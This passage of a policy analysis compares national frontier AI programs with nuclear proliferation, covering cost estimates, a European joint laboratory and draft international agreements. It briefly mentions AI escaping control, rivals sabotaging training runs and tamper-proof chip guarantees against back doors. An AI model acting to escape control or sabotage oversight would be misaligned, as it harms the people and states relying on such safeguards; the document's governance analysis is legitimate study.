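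France wanted much more than a modest force, including a hydrogen bomb and submarines to carry it. At the peak in the late 1960s, it was spending around 1 percent of national income a year on the program. At the other extreme, South Africa's six warheads had cost 700 to 800 million rand, roughly $250 million at the time, as President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993.

Sums like these seldom stopped an industrial state determined to have the weapon. Governments that already spent several percent of national income on defence could move money from tanks and aircraft, and they could spread the bill over many years because a slow program still ended with a working bomb. Cost mattered more where the threat was less pressing. Swiss and Swedish officers, for example, lost enthusiasm once they saw that warheads would compete with fighter aircraft for money. In the rule's terms, *C* decided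 the matter only where *pL* was already modest.

### Leicht's estimate

Frontier AI is far more expensive. The weekend after the June cut-off, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimated that a group of allied democracies would have to pay about $500 billion over four years for a frontier laboratory of their own. He warns that his figures for chips and data centres "might be off by a lot" but thinks they have the right order of magnitude.

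| Item | Leicht's estimate (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, installed in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying teams, data and patents from existing companies | 25 |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy, grid improvements and power generation | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
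| Total | 486–511 |

The chips are Blackwell-class, one generation before the Nvidia Rubin chips that Japan and South Korea plan to buy. They would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, about as much as the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Leicht reached the number by assuming that the project needs roughly what one major American laboratory has scheduled, since the project would serve fewer customers but have to do more research to catch up. He dismisses the low training costs quoted for some Chinese models because they cover only the final training run. A laboratory also pays for thousands of experiments before that run and for the AI agents that write much of its code.

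The staff budget is large because the project would have to pay in cash, as it could not offer shares that might rise sharply on the stock market. Leicht allows for seven founders on guaranteed packages of hundreds of millions of dollars each, about 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year, and some 3,000 other technical staff. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving American companies. He wants these people partly because researchers who change jobs bring methods with them, and he expects less knowledge to spread this way as laboratories become more secretive.

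The $80 billion for political protection would fund measures such as cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centres, and cash for people who lose out. Leicht says it is effectively "a package of bribes". Apart from the chips, it is the largest item on the list.

If all goes well, he expects the project to produce its first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first data centres opening, and a frontier model within about two years of launch. The project would then have to find customers, and he thinks governments might need to push their own industries to use its models.

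Leicht says some readers will take his essay as a plan to send to their superiors, while others will take it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, showing that the project cannot be done because of what it would require. He ends closer to the second group, writing of the real world that "none of this will happen".

Spread over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year. By a rough calculation, that is about 0.5 percent of the combined national income of the European Union, Canada and Australia, close to the share the United States spent on its nuclear weapons program in the 1940s and about half the share France spent in the 1960s. It would be around 2.5 percent of national income for Germany alone and nearer 4 percent for France. Cost therefore rules out a frontier program for any one European state unwilling to fund it on the scale of a second defence budget, but a bloc could bear it, though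 the burden would be heavy. Germany set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025, though that money is spread over twelve years and pays for railways and bridges that voters can see.

Treasuries have other reasons to refuse. In an interview published by Reed (2026), Leicht said that $500 billion "isn't actually that much money" for the G7 without the United States, but that probably no treasury in the world would happily pay for its share. The project has no clear business case, and American pressure or domestic opposition could end it halfway. In the rule, these doubts concern *s*, the chance of success, more than *C*. A government that can afford a project can still refuse to fund it if the risk of failure is too high.

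### Who would join, and who might leave

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the members most likely to commit at short notice. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join because they need American security guarantees. This is one way military protection could restrain an AI program. South Korea's alliance has done little to reduce its wish for a frontier model, but it lets Washington threaten to withdraw protection if Seoul joins a project that Washington dislikes. The guarantee affects *P*, the penalty, but hardly affects *p*.

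Members could also leave. Washington would have strong reasons to deal with them one at a time, and Leicht imagines it offering a close ally, most likely Britain, large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. To discourage departures, he proposes that members hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they cannot take back if they leave. A departing member would also lose its shares in the laboratory.

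Whether a joint project is worth starting can depend on how likely its members are to stay, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a project needs all five of its members. Success would be worth 100 to the group, the cost is 40, and the chance of success is 0.5 if everybody stays. If each member has a 0.9 chance of staying, the chance that all five stay is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The project is then worth 0.5 × 0.59 × 100 = 29.5, which is less than it costs, so the group should not start. Now suppose the technology and the cost are the same, but members who leave forfeit their contributions, which raises each member's chance of staying to 0.98. The chance that all five stay is then about 0.90, the project is worth about 45, and the group builds it.

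A joint project can sometimes do without one of its members. Leicht takes Airbus as his model of public ownership. The British government joined the planning for Airbus in 1967 but withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. West Germany easily replaced the money by raising its own share to half, the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to build the wings, and Britain bought back in ten years later. A frontier laboratory could probably replace a member's funding too, but if the Netherlands left and took ASML with it, the others would lose their best protection against an American ban on chip sales.

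Leicht calls that protection a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to the project, the members would withhold chipmaking machines, materials and perhaps memory chips that American companies need. He hopes that Nvidia, which likes having many customers, would then argue the project's case in Washington. He also relies on American officials tolerating a project they expect to fail. That assumption gets weaker as the project does better, and he concedes that American intelligence agencies might then press for a stop. The project would face the most pressure shortly before it succeeded, after most of the money had been spent.

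De Gaulle's kind of defection is less likely in AI. He left because France could finish a bomb alone, but no member of Leicht's coalition could run 3 million chips without the others. The danger is a better offer from outside the coalition. West Germany had such an offer in the late 1950s, when Washington offered its NATO allies nuclear weapons that they could fire only with American consent.

### The European Future AI Initiative

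Six months after Leicht's essay, seven European states announced a joint laboratory. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative at a summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the European Commission's support. At the same summit, eight large companies pledged to work together on AI.

The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, according to the Lebanese news site Libnanews. Private partners account for €800 million of that over five years, in money, computing time and engineering help. The launch statement does not say how much cash the laboratory will receive. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the private share to AMD, the American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the retail group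 that backs Cohere. For comparison, Leicht notes that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster from xAI.

The seven states are studying whether to set aside 100 million chip-hours a year on public computers for five years. A public consortium would pool this time and own a non-profit company that would run the laboratory, hire the researchers and divide the time among projects. Other states may join. Each state still has to approve its participation under its own procedures, and the organisers have not yet chosen a director. They plan to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

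The laboratory will work on models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. A model of the physical world predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as a robot arm pushing a box, whereas a chat assistant writes answers. According to Libnanews, the laboratory is meant to fund work that needs more resources than a university team has and is too far from the market for many investors. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says it will work on frontier AI models to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Both descriptions can be true if "frontier" means research that nobody has done yet, so the laboratory will not necessarily train a frontier model.

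### The sovereign technology fund

A week earlier, the Commission had announced a much larger sum, a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that would buy direct stakes in European companies working on AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, reports that it would make larger, riskier and longer investments than existing EU schemes. The largest comparable scheme, the Scaleup Europe Fund, has €5 billion. European companies attract only about 5 percent of the world's venture capital, and officials worry that the best startups move abroad or sell to foreign buyers to raise more. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*, the fund is meant to keep these companies in Europe.

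The €50 billion fund does not exist yet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, called the figure a "target scale" and a "sufficient starting point", according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum* reports that the legal proposal contains neither that figure nor a fixed budget, and that the Commission wants the fund to start in 2028. Even if the fund reached full size and spent everything on AI, it would cover about a tenth of Leicht's estimate. Only part of the money will go to AI, and the fund will spread it across shares in many companies, whereas a frontier laboratory needs it all in one place.

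### 11,400 chips and 3 million

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million chip-hours a year equals about 11,400 chips running continuously. Leicht's 3 million chips could do a year's work in 33 hours and all five years' work in a week.

| Project | Chips | Share of Leicht's 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's frontier program | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| European Future AI Initiative, if the states approve the full allocation | about 11,400 (equivalent) | 0.4% |
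| Japan's Noetra | 27,500 | 0.9% |
| One large EU "gigafactory" after its second phase | at least 100,000 | 3.3% |
| Leicht's proposal | about 3,000,000 | 100% |

The rows are not exactly comparable. The Korean and Japanese chips are a newer generation than Leicht's, and nobody has said which machines the European hours would come from. Libnanews points out that the value of those hours also depends on whether researchers can use enough chips at once, since ten thousand chips spread across several national computing centres cannot train one large model as well as ten thousand in one building. On the other hand, the European laboratory would not have to run a service for customers, so all its time could go to research. The gap is still more than 250-fold, and these differences do not close it.

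The fourth row is Europe's closest attempt at the necessary scale. In February 2025 the European Commission (2025) promised four AI gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each, a partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" that would develop "the most advanced very large models". CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run jointly since 1954. The plan now has seven sites. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reports that this summer's tender asked for at least 40,000 processors in a first phase and 100,000 by the end of the second. Seven sites of that size would hold 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of Leicht's number. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* reports that the EU plans to give four of the sites half as much money as the other three. Many companies and public bodies would share the sites.

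The money is also uncertain. The EU would contribute up to €5 billion and the host states at least as much, hoping to attract more than €20 billion from private investors. Only €1 billion of the EU's share comes from its current budget, according to *Policy & Sovereignty*, a post on the specialist site PostQuantum. The rest depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating. Winners should hear early next year and would then have about 18 months to open.

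### Restrained, priced out or trying another route

No European state can afford a frontier AI program on its own, so the lack of a Dutch or Italian one is weak evidence of what those governments want.

The seven states together are harder to classify. With the rest of the EU, they have the income to pay. They would fit the definition of restraint if they had considered a full-scale project and turned it down, but nobody seems to have proposed one to them, and no European institution has the power to decide on one. Leicht's $125 billion a year is more than half of the EU's annual budget, which governments fix seven years at a time and spend mostly on farming and poorer regions. In 1957 three defence ministers could start a joint nuclear program by signing a secret paper, but a laboratory on this scale would need votes in many national parliaments, any of which could refuse.

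The new laboratory's research plan suggests a third reading, that Europe is betting on another technical route. The bet makes sense up to a point. If better AI depends on models of the physical world, a laboratory with strong scientists and 11,400 chips might find something that the American companies have missed. The initiative also costs only about one four-hundredth as much as Leicht's project. If his has a 40 percent chance of success, the European one needs only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning the same prize to offer equal value for money.

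Leicht calls such bets long shots. He would include them in a broad portfolio, but he expects a company with far more computing power and researchers to find any new method first or copy it quickly. The history of the current method supports his view, since Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and other companies built on it. Other companies could adopt a discovery by an open European laboratory just as easily, and those with 3 million chips could use it at full scale.

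The EU's other spending suggests that the research plan is not a considered change of direction. On 19 June the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced support for a conventional open-source language model covering all 24 official EU languages, under a competition called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The Italian company Domyn leads the project. France backs Mistral, which also builds conventional models. Europe is funding several approaches at once, none at the scale of the leaders. The physical-world laboratory looks most like a useful research institute that governments can afford. The states setting it up cannot afford a frontier AI program separately and have not tried to fund one together.

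Leicht complains that the Commission takes good ideas, including the gigafactories, and shrinks them until they are too small to work.

### A falling price and a rising one

In 1963 Robert McNamara expected nuclear weapons to spread as their cost fell. The cost of matching an AI model of a given quality falls every year as methods and chips improve, but the cost of matching the best model rises. Leicht expects his own estimate to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, it had reached $600 billion by the time the seven states met in Paris.

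Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a model as good as today's best and building one at the current frontier both cost 100 now, but the first cost halves each year and the second doubles. After three years, matching today's best model costs 12.5 and matching the frontier costs 800. A state that could just afford the frontier at the start could no longer come close to affording it, while almost any state could afford the older model.

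Cost therefore discourages national frontier AI programs more over time. Cheap older models add to this effect as long as they are good enough for most work. By contrast, a cheaper way to make an old-fashioned bomb would have made nuclear proliferation easier.

Cost does much less to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. A model that can find serious flaws in banking software is still dangerous after a better one is built, just as an old bomb is. Within a few years, many states and companies will be able to afford a model with the skills that worried American officials about Fable 5 in June 2026. If the officials were right to worry, those models will be dangerous too, though defenders will have better tools by then, which may reduce the harm.

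### The case for adoption first

Governments could use the money to deploy existing AI. Although Leicht talks of a moonshot, he prefers this kind of strategy for now. Allied countries would negotiate access, attract American investment and concentrate on what AI companies cannot supply. In the interview with Reed, he gave the example of medicine, where a model may propose a cure but somebody has to run the trials and build the factory. If a new material takes 24 months to get from the laboratory to the production line, having the idea three months earlier is worth little.

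He adds that this holds only while the physical world is slow. If factories become highly automated and each product's data quickly improves the next, a company three months ahead may keep extending its lead. He also thinks adoption requires letting workers change jobs more easily, which European governments find hard to do when voters most want protection from dismissal.

On 30 November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI gave the Commission a blueprint calling for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Simpler rules and faster certification cost governments very little.

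One drawback of adoption is that it raises *L*. A hospital system that has rebuilt its work around an American model loses more in a cut-off than one that never adopted it. Suppose the loss is 40 for a country that uses AI lightly and 100 for one that uses it everywhere, and that the chance of losing access is 0.2. Adoption then adds 12 to the expected loss (0.2 × 60). It is still the better choice if the extra use brings more than 12 in benefits, which seems likely for a technology this widely useful. A country can also limit the added loss by building AI latency as a fallback.

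Leicht argues against keeping a permanent fallback model. He says importing is cheaper if Washington allows access to frontier models, and that if Washington cuts off access, a developer following a few months behind will no longer be able to see what it is following. This argument doesn't address temporary bans. The only ban so far lasted eighteen days, and a hospital would need a spare model during a ban of that length.

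Waiting also makes a frontier AI program more expensive, whereas Switzerland could study a bomb for twenty years without greatly raising the cost of eventually building one. If Leicht's estimate keeps rising at the same rate, a group of states that starts by adopting existing AI and decides in mid-2028 to build its own will need about $900 billion.

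## Draft agreements under which states would forgo advanced AI

A government would give up much less by waiting to build a frontier model if its rivals waited too, and states usually arrange this by treaty. The NPT has served this purpose for nuclear weapons since it came into force in 1970. Several authors have now drafted or sketched similar agreements for AI.

### The NPT's bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had exploded one before 1967. Every other member promises never to make or acquire them and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear material.

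In return, Article IV recognises these members' right to civilian nuclear technology and commits suppliers to share it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members also gain some confidence that their neighbours are abstaining, because the same inspectors visit all of them. This confidence mattered a great deal to Argentina and Brazil, which both had enrichment programs. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and both joined the NPT by 1998. Under the rule, a neighbour without a bomb lowers *L*, since a protector's failure would do less harm.

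For a long time, the nuclear powers did a poor job of keeping their side of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It has about 12,000 today. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret weapons program until after the 1991 Gulf War. Yet about 190 states have joined the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

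### Why Washington and Moscow had to agree first

For years the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a text. The United States planned to let NATO allies, including West Germany, help run a fleet armed with nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union rejected any treaty that allowed West Germany a share in such weapons. The United States eventually dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The other states could then bargain over the terms. The drafts had no disarmament article, but Mexico and other non-nuclear states got one added over the following months.

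Neither superpower could have kept other states from building nuclear weapons alone. Each protected or armed many of the states that might have built them, so it could put pressure on those states. But neither would restrain its allies while the other remained free to arm its own. The superpowers also feared some of the same countries getting the bomb. A West German bomb, for example, would have alarmed Moscow and split NATO.

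A treaty on AI would need both the United States and China to join, for similar reasons. The United States could hardly ask South Korea to stop training large models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs.

The treaty would also have to satisfy two kinds of state. Allies mostly worry that their supplier will cut them off, as Washington did in June 2026, while rivals worry that the leader will use AI against them. The NPT addressed both concerns in one document, but most AI proposals address only one.

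### A limit on training runs

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit others.

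The draft bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also restricts research into better training methods, because these would let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computation. States could keep using current AI.

These limits would stop far more than frontier programs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Switzerland's larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about six times the ban's threshold. The draft would therefore outlaw a university project that is not generally considered dangerous. It would rule out every national option more ambitious than adapting an existing model.

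Scher and colleagues set the line so low because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods keep increasing what a given amount of computing can do. They also want to limit what anyone could do out of inspectors' sight, so no one could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two lines if every chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half an H100's peak speed.

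| Number of chips | Time to reach 10²² (approval needed) | Time to reach 10²⁴ (banned) |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the most allowed without monitoring | 7 days | 2 years |
| 10,000, the number South Korea plans to buy | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000, one large European gigafactory | under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

South Korea's chips will be faster than H100s, so its $3.5 billion program would reach the ban within about a day.

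The coalition would combine supply-chain records, intelligence, electricity-use data, surprise inspections and whistleblower tips to find the chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the data centres. Signatories could also use their own spies, since the draft protects independent checks, especially those by the United States and China. A country such as Switzerland would have to rely mostly on the coalition's inspectors.

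The benefits of signing are less clear. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions for states that need more pressure to join. They expect most governments to come to fear superintelligence themselves and join for that reason. If that happens, *V* turns negative, since a successful program would endanger the country that built it. A government without that fear would see itself giving up a lot for vaguely defined benefits.

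The draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop as well. But the paper concedes that the United States would give up its lead, that industry and financial markets would suffer, that inspectors might learn secrets, and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### Sabotage and denial

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any state close to dominating the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might corrupt training runs or, in the extreme, bomb data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war, and they think it already describes relations between the AI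 superpowers. They do not ask states to sign a treaty.

The paper's separate non-proliferation measures have a different target, "rogue actors", by which it means terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, protect the parameters of the strongest models from theft, and push companies to block malicious users. The paper does not ask France or Japan to forgo frontier AI, and it even urges states to make their own advanced chips and adopt AI quickly.

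So this plan offers a middle power nothing in return for staying out of the race, except that the threat of sabotage may stop the United States or China from overpowering everyone else. A state that builds advanced AI is unlikely to face sabotage while it remains far behind. As it nears the front, the threat lowers *s*, its chance of success, much as American opposition would for Leicht's coalition laboratory.

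Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, doubt that the arrangement would be stable. Each power has to be able to see into its rivals' projects and damage them, so a laboratory's security would have to keep out terrorists but not a rival's intelligence service. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high. Sabotage can also make a state more determined to build. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons program, the one that inspectors later missed.

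### Chips for Peace

Allies might respond better to a share of the benefits. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed that the United States and its partners form a club called Chips for Peace. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely, including with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop non-members from undercutting them, and chip controls are an obvious tool for doing so.

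The name comes from Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. That program is a warning as well as a model. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. A club that shared chips would run the same risk, because recipients could use them to train their own models. Sharing only access to models would avoid this risk, but members could have their access cut off.

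Members of O'Keefe's club would promise to build carefully, but a member with a safe laboratory could still build at the frontier. The club might still produce restraint as a side effect. If sharing were reliable, it would work as an access guarantee and lower *p*, and most members could decide that their own program was not worth the money. Members could tell fairly easily whether benefits were being shared, since each would notice if its own stopped arriving. It would be much harder to see whether the leading members were really regulating their own companies.

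### Promises built into chips

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, suggest building commitments between rivals into hardware so that they don't depend on goodwill. Each AI chip would carry a second, tamper-proof processor that can prove what the chip has done and restrict what it will do. One use they list is a sovereignty guarantee, under which a state could let others have stronger AI if their chips could not run it in ways that threatened the state's independence.

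The state would have to trust the chips, and much of the report is about how it could. Suspicious governments could design the processor together and make each party justify every choice, so that nobody could easily hide a back door. Two hostile blocs could also each make their own version, and the chip would lock if the two versions gave different results. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished chips.

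If they sampled one chip in a thousand, a cheat who slipped 1,000 doctored chips into the supply would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being caught at that stage. With 5,000 doctored chips, the chance would be over 99 percent. Sampling would therefore work well against a large secret training program but do little against theft. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one chip to get a powerful model out, and the sample would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching that chip.

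Countries outside the two blocs could trust the design only if they trusted the blocs not to collude. That is a serious weakness for France or India, which would fear an agreement between the United States and China to hold everyone else back.

### Reassuring a rival

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States could also try to convince its adversaries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it became strong enough to do so. The United States would keep building advanced AI, since the restraint applies only to its use. The aim is to stop an adversary from attacking first out of fear. If the promise were believable, it would also give a rival less reason to race.

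Patell and Guest argue that the promise need not be perfect. To attack preventively, an adversary has to believe that AI can make one country dominant, that the United States will get there first, and that it would then use its power ruthlessly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival puts these chances at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, so the chance of disaster is their product, 0.1. If it would lose 1,000 in the disaster and 80 in a preventive war, it expects to lose 100 by waiting, so it attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last estimate to 0.3, the expected loss from waiting falls to 75 and the rival holds off. A rival already certain of the first two points would be much harder to reassure, because its last estimate would have to fall below 0.08. This difference illustrates why Patell and Guest think uncertainty helps.

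Private ownership of the laboratories does little to reassure rivals. Research shows that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

Most ways of making a promise believable work badly when the reward for breaking it is so large. Spending money to show good faith proves little, since a country that planned to dominate everyone would gladly spend it too. A public pledge puts a country's reputation at stake, but the country might stop caring about that once it was dominant. A future president may also have different goals. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But a sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

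A stronger guarantee would be to remove the dangerous abilities from American AI, or make it refuse requests to use them, and prove this to outsiders. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and even reliable refusals would cover only the dangers people had thought of. AI that speeds up research in general may lead to a weapon no one had foreseen, which ordinary engineers could then build without any model's help. Hendrycks and colleagues give the possible example of a technology that makes the oceans transparent, exposing nuclear submarines.

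A state that had given up its own frontier program might learn of such a weapon when it was already years behind. The NPT's members took a smaller risk because they knew in 1968 what a nuclear weapon could do, and an industrial country that changed its mind could build one within years. Patell and Guest suggest that reassurance may have to last only until the rival catches up, but under a treaty that keeps the rival from catching up, it would have to last indefinitely.

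### When a party leaves

Such a treaty might not last. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke asks how one should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a limit on training computation, that a few weaker states stay out, and that reputation is the signatories' main incentive to comply.

Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which developers could safely go further, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If governments could not agree on these conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it lapse. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

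He derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which an outsider gets enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond just as the outsider's was ready. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how a member can misuse a withdrawal clause. The treaty requires three months' notice, not the six that Finke reports. North Korea gave notice in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and left in 2003. By then it had a plant for extracting plutonium, much of it built while North Korea was a member, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Many governments still regard the withdrawal as invalid, but North Korea remains nuclear-armed.

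A state that left an AI agreement could use the chips it already had, without building a special plant, for a training run a hundred times the size at which MIRI's ban begins. At the speed assumed in the table, South Korea's 10,000 chips would take almost four months. A country with 3 million chips, the number Leicht expects a leading American laboratory to have, would take about nine hours. Leaving would therefore be easiest for the strongest parties. If the United States left, members that had closed their laboratories would be further from the frontier than when they signed.

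American governments sometimes leave agreements. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, and the United States has left the Paris climate agreement twice. A fixed end date is also a problem because, as Finke warns, developers would prepare for it. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships until the end of 1936. Its engineers were already designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and shipbuilders began building it in 1937.

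### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China are far from a treaty of this kind. At their summit in Washington in late September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, including a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Before the meeting, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. His preparatory talks in New York did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

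In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

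None of this limits how capable a model either country may build. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and in May he said he doubted there would be talks if China were ahead. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

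Neither the United States nor China appears to have proposed limits on what third countries may build. The closest they have come is a plan from their May summit, described in AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, to keep the strongest models away from criminals and terrorists. The plan resembles the non-proliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* and does not apply to states. In November the United States started requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as reported in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But it acted alone, over Chinese protests, and was targeting Chinese companies. China says it wants the United Nations to take the central role in governing AI, which would give third countries a vote.

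In the 1960s, the superpowers worried about a West German bomb. Today, the best models from outside the United States and China are too far behind to worry either government much. That would change if the two countries agreed to stop advancing their models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer would then catch up, probably within a couple of years, so limits on third countries would matter as soon as the United States and China accepted their own.

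Third countries could lose access to the best models even without a treaty. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Washington already decides who may use the strongest American models and that China is moving towards keeping its own best models closed. If both countries restricted access, other governments could rely less on free models as a fallback and would have a stronger case for a national program.

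### A frozen monopoly

India never joined the NPT, largely because it objected to a treaty that let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. A treaty on AI would invite the same complaint. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would run the executive council and keep the best existing models. Other countries would be held to weaker models, and the ban on research into better methods would block their cheapest way to catch up. Under a limit on computing alone, which Finke assumes, other countries' models would slowly improve and the leaders' advantage would shrink.

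The usual answer is that the leading states could share the benefits of AI. Barnett and Scher suggest this as a way to move from mutual sabotage to an agreement, and it is the central idea of Chips for Peace. The NPT's record on sharing is mixed. Suppliers sold reactors widely, but many developing countries thought the suppliers' club of the 1970s broke the spirit of Article IV by limiting access to enrichment and reprocessing technology. They stayed in the treaty anyway, but they were giving up less than a state would by forgoing advanced AI.

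In the example from the June cut-off, the stronger state had a program worth 9 at a cost of 8, so it would lose only 1 by promising not to build it. It would still face a 0.3 chance of losing foreign access, which would mean a loss of 100. If a spare model would recover 40 of that, the state would lose a further 0.3 × 40 = 12 on average under a treaty that stopped it from keeping a good spare. Most of its objection would be to the ban on modest models.

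Negotiators could ask states to give up less by raising the limit, so that countries could go on training models like Apertus. Scher and his colleagues would answer that better methods might make a higher limit dangerous. The leaders could instead give members copies of good models, which no one could later switch off. But each copy could be stolen, and one of the main aims of *Superintelligence Strategy* is to keep the parameters of the strongest models out of the wrong hands.
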